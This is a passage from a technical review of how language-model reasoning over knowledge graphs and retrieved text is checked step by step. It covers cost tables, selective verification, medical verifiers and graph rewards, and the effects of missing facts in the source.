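| System | Source and conditions | Time | Model calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | Luo and colleagues; WebQSP, one A100 GPU | 2.60 s | 2 | 521 |
| GCR | the same | 3.60 s | 2 | 231 |
| ToG | the same | 16.14 s | 11.6 | 7,069 |
| FiDeLiS | Sui and colleagues; WebQSP, GPT-3.5 | 43.83 s | 10.7 | 2,452 |
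| FiDeLiS | WebQSP, GPT-4o | 37.82 s | 10.7 | 2,452 |
| FiDeLiS | WebQSP, GPT-4o-mini | 24.31 s | 10.7 | 2,452 |
| FiDeLiS with ToG's retrieval | WebQSP | 74.26 s | 10.7 | 6,437 |
| FiDeLiS | CWQ, GPT-3.5 | 74.59 s | 15.2 | 2,741 |
| FiDeLiS | CWQ, GPT-4o | 50.12 s | 15.2 | 2,741 |
| FiDeLiS | CWQ, GPT-4o-mini | 42.54 s | 15.2 | 2,741 |
| FiDeLiS with ToG's retrieval | CWQ | 132.59 s | 15.2 | 5,372 |
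| Readi | Cheng and colleagues; questions over graphs, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | not given | 1.55 edits, plus a draft and an answer | not given |
| GraphRunner | Kashmira and colleagues; GRBench, GPT-4 | 2.5 to 7.1 times faster than Graph-CoT | 2 if the first plan passes | 3.0 to 12.9 times cheaper than Graph-CoT |
| SAFE | Kwon and colleagues; three sets of Wikipedia questions | not given | fewer than 15 | about 48,000, or 5,300 after caching |

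The times can be compared within a paper but not between papers. In the table, ToG looks more than twice as fast as FiDeLiS on WebQSP, although it makes slightly more calls. Each ToG call took 1.4 seconds in Luo and colleagues' test, while each FiDeLiS call took 4.1 seconds in Sui and colleagues' test. Different models, hardware and connections could easily explain the difference. Changing only the model cut FiDeLiS's time on WebQSP from 44 seconds to 24, with the same number of calls and tokens.

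Sui and colleagues conclude that FiDeLiS is about 1.7 times as fast as ToG, but they compared it with a version of FiDeLiS that differs only in using ToG to retrieve candidates. That version makes just as many calls but processes more text, so the 1.7 figure measures the benefit of better retrieval, not the time the checks add.

The number of calls is a steadier measure than seconds, but some calls do more work than others. GCR produces ten paths in a single call to a small model, and widening that search from one path to twenty raised its time from 1.4 to 7.8 seconds. The table also leaves out training. Tuning GCR's small model took 14.5 hours on two A100s, or 29 GPU-hours. If a second on one A100 counts the same for both systems, GCR has to answer about 8,300 questions before the 12.5 seconds it saves per question over ToG add up to its training time. FiDeLiS, Readi and GraphRunner need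 no training.

### Why working step by step is expensive

Most of the time goes to consulting a model again at each step, whether to choose a hop or to judge one. Looking up facts is fast. In Luo and colleagues' measurements, collecting every path within two hops of a question's entities took an average of 0.013 seconds, about a hundredth of the time of one ToG call.

Most step-by-step systems also send the model the same text repeatedly. Suppose the instructions and examples take 1,500 tokens and each step adds 300. Six calls then use 6 × 1,500 + 300 × (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 13,500 input tokens. A system that makes one call for the plan and one for the answer might use 3,000. At the GPT-4 price that Kashmira and colleagues used, $30 per million input tokens, the six calls cost about 40 cents and the two calls cost 9 cents, a ratio within the range they reported.

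Kwon and colleagues avoid much of this repetition with prefix caching, which stores the model's internal results for text it has already processed. Across 3,000 questions, SAFE's two models had to read 144.2 million tokens, but 128.3 million of them (89%) were already in the cache. The verifier benefited most, because it rereads the same passages at every step and writes little. Its share of the tokens fell from 70% before caching to 31% afterwards.

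In the six-call example, caching would leave 1,500 + 5 × 300 = 3,000 tokens to process, no more than for the two-call system. GraphRunner's cost advantage over Graph-CoT might therefore shrink considerably if both used caching. Step-by-step systems would still be slower, because each call must wait for the previous one. Users who pay per token would save money only if the provider charges less for cached text.

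Limiting retries also helps, since SAFE's accuracy barely improved after three retries per step. Its accuracy was 84.4% with up to ten steps and 84.7% with up to thirteen. The self-check used many more calls as the limit rose, without comparable gains, so the outside verifier was more accurate and used fewer calls.

Some checks also save calls. With its default settings, FiDeLiS makes up to 21 calls per question, but it averages 10.7 on WebQSP and 15.2 on CWQ because its global check often stops the search early. A check on whether to stop can therefore offset some of the calls it adds, but a check on whether a step is valid saves calls only if that step would otherwise have taken the search in a wrong direction.

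### Checking only the doubtful steps

If judged checks take the most compute, a system could reserve them for steps that are likely to be wrong. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) takes this approach. It treats verifier calls as the main computational load in reasoning, limits the number of calls per problem, and looks for the policy that makes the fewest calls while keeping accuracy high.

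The saving depends on how well the system predicts which steps are wrong. The earlier checker catches 90% of invalid steps and rejects 5% of valid ones, and 67% of steps are valid before checking. If a filter sends it only half of the steps, including 80% of the invalid ones, the system catches 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of invalid steps, and about 88% of accepted steps are valid instead of 95%. The chance that a path is fully valid falls from 86% to 67% for three steps, and from 60% to 27% for ten. Halving the checks therefore makes long paths much less likely to be fully valid unless the filter is very good.

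Several systems use the model's own uncertainty to decide when to retrieve or check. *EviGraph* (2026) describes two earlier examples. FLARE retrieves text when the model is unsure of what it is about to write, and Self-RAG learns when to retrieve and how to criticize what it finds. ProgRAG's uncertainty check does something similar with a graph, but Park and colleagues compared it only with no check. Their result therefore does not show how much accuracy checking every answer would have added, or how much computation it would have taken.

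In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compared selective checks with constant ones, but for complete answers and without a knowledge source. A small model, Qwen3-4B, attempted each problem with a limit of 4,096 tokens. A second program, trained on earlier attempts, predicted whether a check would repair the answer. If it predicted a repair, Qwen3-4B ran at least two tests on its answer and changed it only if they failed. The mathematics problems in GSM8K are simpler than those in MATH500.

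| Policy | MATH500, accuracy (%) | Tokens | GSM8K, accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 59.0 | 4,313 | 93.4 | 1,180 |
| Check every answer | 75.5 | 8,125 | 93.4 | 2,932 |
| Check selected answers | 76.3 | 7,104 | 94.5 | 1,335 |
| First attempt with twice the limit | 76.0 | 5,124 | 94.5 | 1,157 |

The selective policy checked 48% of the MATH500 answers and 3% of those on GSM8K. It was at least as accurate as checking every answer, partly because it turned fewer right answers wrong. On MATH500, checking every answer turned 2.2% of answers from right to wrong, compared with 1.0% for selective checking. Checking every answer did more harm on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, where it lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%. These are self-checks, so the result agrees with SAFE's.

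But allowing a longer first attempt matched the selective policy with fewer tokens. Many first attempts had failed only because the model ran out of space. On GSM8K, checking raised accuracy from 16% to 53% on the 38 unfinished attempts and lowered it from 95.7% to 94.6% on the finished ones. The filter could therefore do well by detecting whether the model had finished. A version that used only simple signs, such as an attempt's length and whether it was complete, came within half a point of the best version.

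A graph search can show clear signs of trouble, such as an empty result or a path that ends at an intermediate entity, and Readi calls the model only when one of these appears. An invented fact such as "Place of birth, Tampa" may leave no such sign. It is short and complete, and the model may have generated it with high confidence, so a filter based on length or uncertainty could let it through unchecked. Looking up every step would catch it and take a few thousandths of a second.

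## Medical tests of step checks

Medicine has curated knowledge graphs, guidelines and textbooks to check against, and an invented claim can harm a patient. But checking is harder in medicine because a triple in a medical graph may have strong evidence behind it or almost none, and a true fact may be irrelevant to the patient.

### Predicting later diagnoses

*Cite What You Explore* tests step checks on hospital records. Its system, BAR (Budget-Aware Reasoning), reads a patient's diagnosis codes at discharge. It then estimates the risk that one of eight diseases, such as stroke or sepsis, will first appear in the record of a later admission within 30, 90 or 365 days. The knowledge source is PrimeKG, a graph with about 129,000 entities and 4 million triples from 20 biomedical resources.

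BAR builds a smaller graph for each disease and scores how well each triple is supported:

support = 0.4 × min(1, n/3) + 0.6 × t

Here n is the number of curated resources that contain the triple, and t measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the two entity names match sentences in medical abstracts. BAR drops triples that score below 0.3. If a triple appears in one resource and t is 0.5, it scores 0.43 and BAR keeps it. If t is 0.2, it scores 0.25 and BAR drops it. This filter removed 45% of the candidates on average. Because t ignores the relation between the entities, a sentence denying that a drug causes a disease could count in favor of the claim that it does.

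The system then works in a loop:

1. A language model writes a plan. Each step has a hypothesis, something to look up, and the evidence the model expects to find.
2. BAR fetches triples for the next step and shows the model up to five, ranked by support and relevance to the patient. The model chooses which to keep.
3. A program checks that the chosen triples have enough support and quality and do not repeat earlier evidence.
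4. If they pass, the model judges whether they support the hypothesis.
5. If either check fails, BAR discards the step's evidence, and the model rewrites the rest of the plan.

Each patient has a budget of 2 to 12 units, which is larger when the prediction from the patient's record alone is uncertain. The first lookup uses 1.5 units and each later one uses 1, so a patient gets between one and eleven lookups. Failed lookups also count toward the budget.

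A small neural network, rather than the language model, produces the final risk estimate from the record and the accepted triples. BAR cites up to five of those triples. If fewer than two triples are accepted, or their average quality is below 0.4, BAR predicts from the record alone and cites nothing.

One patient had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. BAR first found evidence that blood can pool in the left atrium and clot more easily. The model then proposed a direct step from pooled blood to a blockage in the brain, which failed verification because the triple had weak support. The step left out the clot, though it was not exactly false. The revised plan went from a clot in the left atrium, to a clot traveling from the heart, to ischemic stroke. BAR kept the evidence it had already accepted, so it lost only the rejected step.

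### Citations with and without verification

In the most useful comparison, three systems use the same disease graphs and the same language model, GPT-4o-mini. ToG-adapt, a version of Think-on-Graph, does not verify the triples it retrieves. VoG-adapt, a version of Verify-on-Graph, verifies each step. The table also includes a version of BAR without verification. Each cell gives the results on two collections of hospital records, MIMIC-III and then MIMIC-IV.

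| System | Citations judged relevant (%) | AUPRC (%) | Tokens per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToG-adapt | 53.2 / 50.2 | 16.2 / 14.6 | 15,358 / 17,148 |
| VoG-adapt | 59.0 / 56.6 | 15.9 / 15.4 | 20,374 / 23,177 |
| BAR without verification | 61.2 / 56.9 | 16.8 / 16.0 | not reported |
| BAR | 77.1 / 73.6 | 19.5 / 18.7 | 10,276 / 11,325 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is high when a system ranks patients who later receive the diagnosis above those who do not. Guessing would score about 2.4% on MIMIC-III, because the diagnoses are rare. Med-BERT, the best of the systems that used only the record, scored 11.4%.

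VoG-adapt's citations were relevant about six points more often than ToG-adapt's, but it used about a third more tokens. Its predictions were not clearly better. Its AUPRC was slightly lower on MIMIC-III, by less than the variation between training runs, and 0.9 points higher on MIMIC-IV. Its AUROC, the measure used earlier for verifiers, was 0.6 points higher on MIMIC-III and 0.8 points higher on MIMIC-IV. The two systems also search differently, so verification may not explain all of these results.

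Removing verification from BAR had a much larger effect. The share of relevant citations fell by about 16 points on both datasets, and AUPRC fell by 2.7 points. Without verification, BAR performed about as well as VoG-adapt, which verifies every step. How much a check helps therefore seems to depend on the rest of the system. BAR's verification includes mechanical tests of how well the sources support a triple, which VoG-adapt lacks, but the ablation does not separate their effect from that of the model's judgment.

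BAR used fewer tokens than either baseline despite its checks, mainly because it shows the model only five candidates at a time. On MIMIC-III, it averaged 9.4 model calls per prediction, compared with 7.9 for ToG-adapt and 13.0 for VoG-adapt. Its AUPRC on that dataset peaked at 19.7% with a maximum budget of 8 units and fell to 19.1% with 20.

Better citations did not always come with better predictions. Training rewards BAR for citations that pass its integrity checks. Without this reward, far fewer citations were relevant, but the predictions hardly changed. Another version always followed the triple with the most support instead of the model's plan. Compared with BAR without verification, this version gave relevant citations more often but made worse predictions.

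KARE-adapt, which retrieves summaries of parts of the graph, was slightly better than BAR at predicting sepsis on both datasets. When the researchers excluded diagnoses recorded within a week of discharge, which may reflect illnesses already present, BAR had no clear lead at 30 days but still led by about three points at 90 and 365 days.

### Relevant citations and correct reasoning

Every triple in this comparison comes from the graph, so the citation scores measure relevance instead of grounding. GPT-4o read the patient's diagnosis codes, the target disease and a cited triple, and judged whether the triple described a mechanism, risk factor or pathway linking them. A triple can meet this standard even if the reasoning around it is wrong. The researchers did not test whether complete reasoning traces were medically correct.

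Two annotators also labelled 300 of these patient-triple pairs. On the 254 pairs they agreed on, the judge's agreement with them was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This figure excludes the 46 pairs they disagreed on. Over all 300 pairs, the judge's kappa was 0.76 with one annotator and 0.65 with the other.

The judge also saw each triple's support score. Unlike the two baselines, BAR uses that score to choose its evidence, so a judge that gives more weight to high-scoring triples would favor BAR. Hiding the score would have made the comparison fairer.

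BAR also benefits from being able to give no citations. It fell back to the record in 15.5% of cases on MIMIC-III and 19.8% on MIMIC-IV, and the citation scores exclude these cases. If it had given the usual number of citations in each of them, all irrelevant, its scores would have been about 65% and 59%, still above VoG-adapt's 59.0% and 56.6%. Giving no citations therefore probably explains only part of BAR's lead on MIMIC-III, but it could explain most of the lead on MIMIC-IV.

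The fallback improves predictions as well, since removing it lowered overall AUPRC. It also reduces the harm from retrieval errors. On MIMIC-IV, the researchers replaced some of the candidate triples at each step with irrelevant ones from the same graph.

| Candidates replaced | AUPRC (%) | Fallback (%) | Citations judged relevant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 | 19.8 | 73.6 |
| 25% | 17.5 | 25.9 | 63.7 |
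| 50% | 16.3 | 34.1 | 50.1 |

With half the candidates replaced, BAR's checks stopped some of the bad evidence and it fell back more often, but half of the triples it did cite were irrelevant.

### Training a checker on medical knowledge

*KGARevion* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does the checking with a model trained on a medical graph, whereas BAR uses a general model. To answer a medical question, a language model writes triples from memory, and the trained reviewer marks each as true or false. The system rewrites the rejected triples, reviews them again, and answers from those that pass. KGARevion was over 5.2% more accurate than 15 other models, but that comparison tested the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the review contributed.

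The reviewer can reject a triple only if both of its entities are in the graph. If either is missing, KGARevion treats the graph as incomplete and keeps the triple. This rule avoids some false rejections, but it would also let through an invented claim about a drug that isn't in the graph.

Guidelines and textbooks cover knowledge that is hard to put into triples, but a checker that reads them needs labelled examples, which are expensive to get from doctors. In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash produce the labels for about $20. They collected chains of reasoning for nearly 12,000 questions, mostly from medical licensing exams, and retrieved passages from guidelines, textbooks and other medical texts. Gemini read the reasoning, the passages and the correct answer, and marked each step 0 or 1. Yun and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict the marks from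 the reasoning and passages, without the answer.

The usual alternative is to continue the reasoning several times from each step and count how often it reaches the correct answer. On a hard question, a sound step can score low because the model makes a mistake later. A physician and two senior medical students labelled 180 steps for comparison. On hard questions, their labels had a correlation of 0.71 with Gemini's but only 0.31 to 0.34 with those from the alternative method. On easier questions, the correlations were 0.74 with Gemini's labels and 0.64 to 0.70 with the alternative's. This evidence is limited because the 180 steps came from only six questions. Gemini was also instructed to give a 0 to explanations that did not match the correct answer, so its labels do not measure grounding alone.

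In one example, a chain of reasoning listed a posterior urethral valve, a blockage in the fetus's urinary tract, as the cause of excess amniotic fluid. According to a retrieved passage, this blockage causes too little fluid. Med-PRM's scores were high for the first four steps and dropped at the fifth, where the error occurred. A checker trained with the cheaper labels and no passages gave that step a fairly high score.

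Med-PRM checks each step only after the whole chain is complete. The generator writes 64 chains per question, and each chain's score is the score of its worst step. The system adds up these scores for each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If three chains end in answer A with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and one ends in B with 0.9, the system picks B even though fewer chains reached it.

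The table shows accuracy on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. The second row shows Llama after further training on reasoning chains that Med-PRM scored highly.

| Generator | Average single answer (%) | Majority vote (%) | Vote weighted by Med-PRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.8 | 74.9 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on selected chains | 67.2 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| UltraMedical 8B | 67.5 | 75.6 | 79.9 |
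| Meerkat 8B | 66.7 | 76.0 | 80.4 |

For the original Llama, about two-thirds of the improvement came from taking a majority vote, which needs no checker, and Med-PRM added 3.4 points. Averaged over seven medical benchmarks, Med-PRM added 2.6 points to the majority vote's 70.0%. A version of Med-PRM trained and run without the retrieved passages did worse than the full version but better than checkers trained with the cheaper labels, so some of the gain comes from better labels and some from using the retrieved passages.

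In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present Med-TIV, a verifier that reads a finished chain, searches medical texts as often as it needs to, and gives one verdict on the whole chain. They used Med-PRM's training data but left out the step labels. Med-TIV gave a 7B model a relative accuracy gain of 23.5% on MedQA over the generator alone, which includes the benefit of sampling many answers. It also matched earlier medical checkers with an eighth as many sampled chains. These findings fit the theoretical result of Jia and colleagues that labels on whole paths can sometimes be enough.

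### Rewards from medical graphs

A graph can also supply rewards while a model is learning to reason. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, generated multiple-choice questions from paths in UMLS, a large medical knowledge graph. They trained Qwen3 models on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 more questions. Leaving aside a penalty for repetition, the reward was

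reward = answer reward + min(1.2 × coverage + 0.3 × b, 1.5)

The answer reward is 0.1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Coverage is the share of words in the path's entity names that also appear in the model's reasoning, and b is 1 if at least two of these words appear there and 0 otherwise.

This reward does not measure whether any step is true. A chain that reaches the wrong answer but mentions three-quarters of the expected words scores −1 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.2, while a chain that reaches the right answer by another route and mentions none of them scores 0.1.

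Adding the reinforcement learning stage to training on worked examples raised the 14B model's accuracy from 75.95% to 83.62%. An ablation with the 8B model measures how much of such a gain comes from the path.

| Training of the 8B model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 70.9 |
| Path reward added | 79.3 |
| Answer reward added | 79.5 |
| Both rewards added | 82.2 |
| Both added, but with no penalty for wrong answers | 68.0 |

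Adding the path reward to the answer reward raised the result by 2.7 points. With a different answer reward, the combination did worse than no reinforcement learning, so the training seems unstable and the 2.7-point gain may not be reliable. When Kansal and Jha skipped the worked examples, models trained with the path reward did worse than those rewarded only for correct answers, at all three training set sizes.

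One of their own examples contains the kind of error this reward misses. The question was what to consider before giving a 17-year-old cancer patient a drug to build muscle. The model correctly chose the risk of birth defects, but it described her as "not yet of childbearing age". The reference path includes brain tumors and the drug hydroxycarbamide, neither of which the model mentioned or needed. Following the path more closely would not have corrected the false statement.

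*Lung-R1* (2026) uses a reward that is closer to a step check. A program extracts the medical claims from the model's reasoning and compares them with a graph of lung diseases:

graph reward = (supported claims + 0.5 × partly supported claims) / all claims

With six supported claims, two partly supported and two unsupported, the reward is 0.7. Unlike the reward for mentioning entities, this one falls when the model adds an unsupported claim. A model could still raise its score by adding safe but irrelevant facts, so *Lung-R1* also rewards correct diagnoses and consistent paths. *FaithMed* (2026) has a judge score each step on criteria such as how well it appraises and applies the retrieved evidence, and rewards steps that score higher than alternatives in a similar situation.

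A program can check the steps without a judge when medical guidelines set out explicit rules. *Beyond Outcome Verification* does this for risk-of-bias assessment, in which reviewers decide whether the way a study was run could have distorted its results. Rewarding each step during training produced an F1 6.5% higher than rewarding only the final verdict, and the steps agreed better with the verdicts. This is a more direct test of step rewards than Kansal and Jha's, though few medical questions have such clear rules.

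### Whether training can replace checks at the time of use

Med-PRM's results do not support the idea that training a model to avoid ungrounded steps could replace checking every answer. Training Llama on the chains that Med-PRM preferred lowered the average accuracy of a single answer from 68.8% to 67.2%. With a plain majority vote over 64 answers, the trained and original models scored almost the same. When Med-PRM weighted the votes, the trained model scored about one point higher.

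That was a simple form of training, where the model imitates selected chains. Reinforcement learning improved Kansal and Jha's models without any check at the time of use, but Kansal and Jha evaluated the answers, not the validity of the steps. Luo and colleagues measured grounding and found that even after training on Freebase paths, their model often wrote paths that were not in Freebase when the constraint was off.

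A trained model would also need further training to learn a new guideline, whereas a checker can use the guideline as soon as someone adds it to the collection.

*MAPLE* (2026) combines the two approaches by training the model during use. The model writes several chains of reasoning for a new question, and a medical checker scores their steps. The system then uses the answer with the most support from the checker as a training target, though nobody has confirmed that it is correct. If the checker approves the same mistake in many chains, the training could teach the model to repeat it.

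## Studies with missing or wrong facts in the source

A checker that reads its source perfectly can still make mistakes if the source is incomplete or wrong. It may reject a true step because the supporting fact is missing, and it will pass a false step that matches an error in the source.

Under the closed-world assumption, any claim missing from a source is false. This suits an airline timetable, where no entry means no flight. Under the open-world assumption, a missing claim is unknown, which suits Freebase and Wikipedia because their contributors have recorded only part of what is true.

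An example adapted from Xu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Generate-on-Graph*, asks for the time zone of Apple's headquarters. One path to the answer has three hops:

- Apple → headquarters → Cupertino
- Cupertino → located in → California
- California → time zone → Pacific Standard Time

If the graph lacks the second triple, a strict lookup check rejects a true step because it treats missing facts as false (the closed-world reading). The system then never reaches the third triple, although it is in the graph. Constrained decoding fails in the same way because no permitted path includes the missing triple.

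*Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (Li and Song, 2026) divides claims into four groups: supported, contradicted, unsupported, and impossible to express in the graph's vocabulary. An open-world check would reject only contradicted claims. For example, the graph lists Mobile as JaMarcus Russell's birthplace, so the check could reject "Tampa", because a person has only one birthplace. It could not reject a claim that he has a child who doesn't exist, because a person can have several children and the graph may not list them all.

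Li and Song also prove that no fixed rule based only on an incomplete graph can reject every false unsupported path and keep every true one. For example, a graph might omit which state Cupertino is in. A rule based only on that graph must treat "Cupertino is in California" the same way whether the city is in California or Nevada, so it would be wrong in one of those cases, however well it searched the graph.

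Their alternative is to make unsupported paths less likely without banning them:

new probability ∝ model's probability × e^(−penalty)

Suppose a model gives a probability of 90% to the Cupertino path and 10% to a fully supported path with a wrong answer. A penalty of 1 on the Cupertino path lowers its probability to 77%, a penalty of 3 lowers it to 31%, and a ban lowers it to zero. Li and Song suggest larger penalties for more complete graphs. Their paper is theoretical, so it gives no evidence of how well this works in practice.

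### How coverage falls with path length

If a graph contains each needed fact with probability c, independently of the others, it contains a complete path of n hops with probability cⁿ.

| Facts present | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | Ten hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% | 35% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% | 11% |
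| 60% | 60% | 36% | 22% | 13% | 0.6% |

To keep 90% of three-hop paths, the graph needs about 97% of the facts.

Real coverage can be better than this if there are several routes to an answer. With 80% of facts present, two separate three-hop routes raise coverage from 51% to 76%. Gaps also tend to cluster around obscure entities, which raises average coverage above cⁿ but makes a strict check fail most often on the entities a model is least likely to know about.

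### Deleting facts from the graph

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of missing facts using 1,000 questions each from CWQ and WebQSP. For each question, they randomly deleted between 20% and 80% of the triples needed to answer it, along with any other relation between the two entities in a deleted triple. Their system, GoG, explores the graph as ToG does but can also generate missing triples from the language model's internal knowledge. The table shows Hits@1 with GPT-3.5, in percent.

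| System and benchmark | Complete graph | 20% deleted | 40% deleted | 60% deleted | 80% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToG, CWQ | 47.2 | 40.5 | 37.9 | 33.7 | 31.4 |
| GoG, CWQ | 55.7 | 44.9 | 44.3 | 36.2 | 34.4 |
| StructGPT, WebQSP | 76.0 | 67.8 | 60.1 | 51.7 | 43.7 |
| ToG, WebQSP | 76.9 | 70.3 | 61.4 | 60.6 | 55.9 |
| GoG, WebQSP | 78.7 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 62.6 | 56.5 |

GPT-3.5 scored 38.8% on CWQ and 62.2% on WebQSP with an ordinary chain of thought and no graph. Once 40% of the needed facts were missing, ToG did about as well as the model alone. (The paper gives ToG's WebQSP score at this level as 61.4% in one table and 63.4% in another.) With 80% missing, ToG did 6 to 7 points worse than the model alone, probably because the remaining facts led it to wrong answers.

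ToG's score fell more slowly than the coverage formula would suggest. With 40% of facts deleted, only 36% of two-hop paths should survive, yet ToG kept 80% of its CWQ score. Its model can answer from memory when the graph lacks a fact, so accuracy after deletion overstates how much of the reasoning is still grounded. ChatKBQA, which turns the whole question into one formal query, can't fall back on memory. With 40% of facts deleted, its CWQ score fell from 76.5% to 39.3%, while RoG's fell from 66.1% to 54.2%.

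Random deletion can also make a question impossible to answer from the graph, so a lower score need not mean worse reasoning. *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces BRINK, a benchmark designed to avoid this. The researchers searched three graphs for rules such as "a child of someone's parent is that person's sibling", then deleted only facts that such a rule could recover from the remaining triples. For example, the graph might lose the triple naming Jaxon as Justin Bieber's brother but keep the triples that link both to their father, Jeremy.

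Most of the six systems tested did noticeably worse on the incomplete graphs. All six became less likely to include the answer whose direct triple was missing, even when they found another correct answer. RoG and GNN-RAG, which learn from training questions, declined less than the untrained ToG and Plan-on-Graph. When asked to name the actor Ian Holm's spouse, one system retrieved a triple listing Penelope Wilton as his spouse but answered "Marriage".

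The remaining facts support reasonable guesses about the deleted ones but don't prove them. Zhou and colleagues accepted a rule if its conclusion was in the graph at least 30% of the time when its conditions held. Under one rule, a Nokia phone is inferred to belong to a product series because its successor does. A strict lookup would reject the inferred triple. A judge might accept it, but one lenient enough to do so would also accept some false inferences.

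*GR-Agent* gives a model tools for finding such alternative routes and a memory for the evidence it collects. It beat other untrained systems and performed about as well as trained ones, on both complete and incomplete graphs.

### Gaps near the question and gaps near the answer

In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) varied where facts were missing from the graph while keeping the question the same. They gave systems a small graph for each of 1,050 questions and removed up to 30% of its triples at random, around the entity in the question, or around the answer. The table shows F1 with the complete graph and the points lost in each condition. A negative loss means the score rose.

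| System | Complete graph | Random | Near the question | Near the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSM, a trained graph network | 46.7 | 3.0 | −24.1 | 12.1 |
| StructGPT | 52.9 | 9.6 | −0.7 | 13.8 |
| ToG | 79.5 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| GoG | 81.7 | 12.1 | 2.3 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, given the triples | 85.3 | 11.1 | 3.0 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, given the triples | 90.0 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 17.0 |

All 13 systems in the study lost the most, 10.3 to 21.3 points, when facts near the answer were missing. Losing facts near the question often did little harm and sometimes helped, presumably because it removed distractions.

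A strict step check fails if any hop is missing, whether it is the first or the last. These systems apparently often found the answer without tracing the whole path, although some of the triples near the question may not have been on the path. A system that checked every hop might therefore lose more coverage than these scores suggest.

GoG lost more than ToG when the gaps were near the answer, even though GoG is designed to fill gaps. Both systems used Qwen2.5-7B here, which may be too small to know the missing facts.

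### A missing passage

The same problem occurs with text. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues, 2026) sorted questions by whether a search had found all the required evidence. On HotpotQA questions with a bridge entity, accuracy was 97.7% when the evidence was complete and 34.6% when it was incomplete.

Kwon and colleagues tested whether a verifier could recover evidence missing from the source. They removed one needed passage from each question's context and retrained SAFE's verifier to recognize missing evidence and write a search query. A word-matching search then returned three passages from the full collection. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three generators with 100 questions per benchmark.

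| Benchmark | One passage missing | With the verifier's search |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 36.7 | 93.3 |
| HotpotQA | 55.0 | 88.3 |
| MuSiQue | 43.0 | 75.7 |
| Average | 44.9 | 85.8 |

With the search, accuracy was close to the 86% that the same generators averaged in SAFE's main experiment, where no passage was missing. The verifier therefore helped more by triggering a search for evidence than it could have by rejecting steps.

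This was a favorable test, since every question lacked exactly one passage and the search collection contained it. The experiment also does not separate the benefit of recognizing a gap from the benefit of searching, so a system that always searched might have done as well. No question had complete evidence, so the experiment could not show how often the verifier searches unnecessarily.

### Benchmark questions that fail a grounding check

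The sources supplied with benchmark questions can have gaps. To select questions for SAFE, Kwon and colleagues had a model turn each question's supporting passages into triples, merge different names for the same entity, and look for a connected path to the reference answer. They found no such path for 3.1% of HotpotQA's validation questions, 7.2% of 2WikiMultihopQA's and 14.2% of MuSiQue's.

Some of these questions are faulty. One asks where the composer Erich Wolfgang Korngold died, but the passages give only the year. Another asks for the nationality of the director of the film *3000 Nights*. The passages describe her as Palestinian, but the reference answer is Lebanon. A third depends on Lauren Bacall's marriage to Humphrey Bogart, which the passages never mention, so a strict check would reject this required step even though it is true.

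The procedure also rejected valid questions. One asks which city is home to the newspaper that sponsors a peace initiative edited by Beena Sarwar. The passages connect her to the initiative, the initiative to the Jang group, and the *Daily Jang* to Karachi. The program may have failed to link the group with its newspaper. Another question requires comparing two film directors' birth years, both of which are in the passages.

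Kwon and colleagues do not report how many rejections were mistakes, so the 3% to 14% is not an estimate of how many benchmark questions are faulty. When they added 5,300 examples based on rejected questions to the verifier's training data, SAFE's average accuracy fell from 85.6% to 83.0%. This suggests that leaving such examples out helped overall, despite the filter's mistakes.

### Filling gaps from memory

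When a fact is missing, GoG retrieves related triples, has the model propose new ones several times, and then has the same model choose the most plausible. In the Apple example, given that Cupertino is in California, the model could write that the city is in the Pacific time zone.

Having the model write new triples helped only slightly when Xu and colleagues tested that step separately. With Qwen1.5-72B and 40% of the needed facts deleted, it raised GoG's CWQ score from 48.6% to 50.6%. With GPT-3.5 and at least 60% deleted, GoG did worse on CWQ than the same model with no graph. The new triples are also ungrounded, and only the model that wrote them checks them.

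*Paths-over-Graph* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's memory to guide the search. The system first looks for graph paths that connect the entities in the question. If these are not enough, it uses the model's suggestions to explore further, but it still retrieves the paths from the graph. The paths therefore stay grounded, but the system cannot recover a fact that the graph lacks.

### Searching text and leaving gaps open

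A system can also look for missing facts in a second source. Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, present TGComplete, which searches Wikipedia whenever a graph path breaks off. It extracts a candidate fact and computes

score = 0.35 × a + 0.65 × b

Here, a measures how many articles mention both entities close together, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model sets b to 1 if the text supports the fact, 0.6 if the support is uncertain, and 0 if it does not support the fact. TGComplete adds the fact if the score is at least 0.5, so clear support is enough on its own, but an uncertain verdict also needs some agreement between articles. If the first search fails, TGComplete makes up to two more with the same threshold and then leaves the gap open.

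The system also rejects a candidate if it conflicts with the graph on a relation that should have only one value, such as place of birth. The list of these relations includes "spouse", so the rule could reject a true second marriage.

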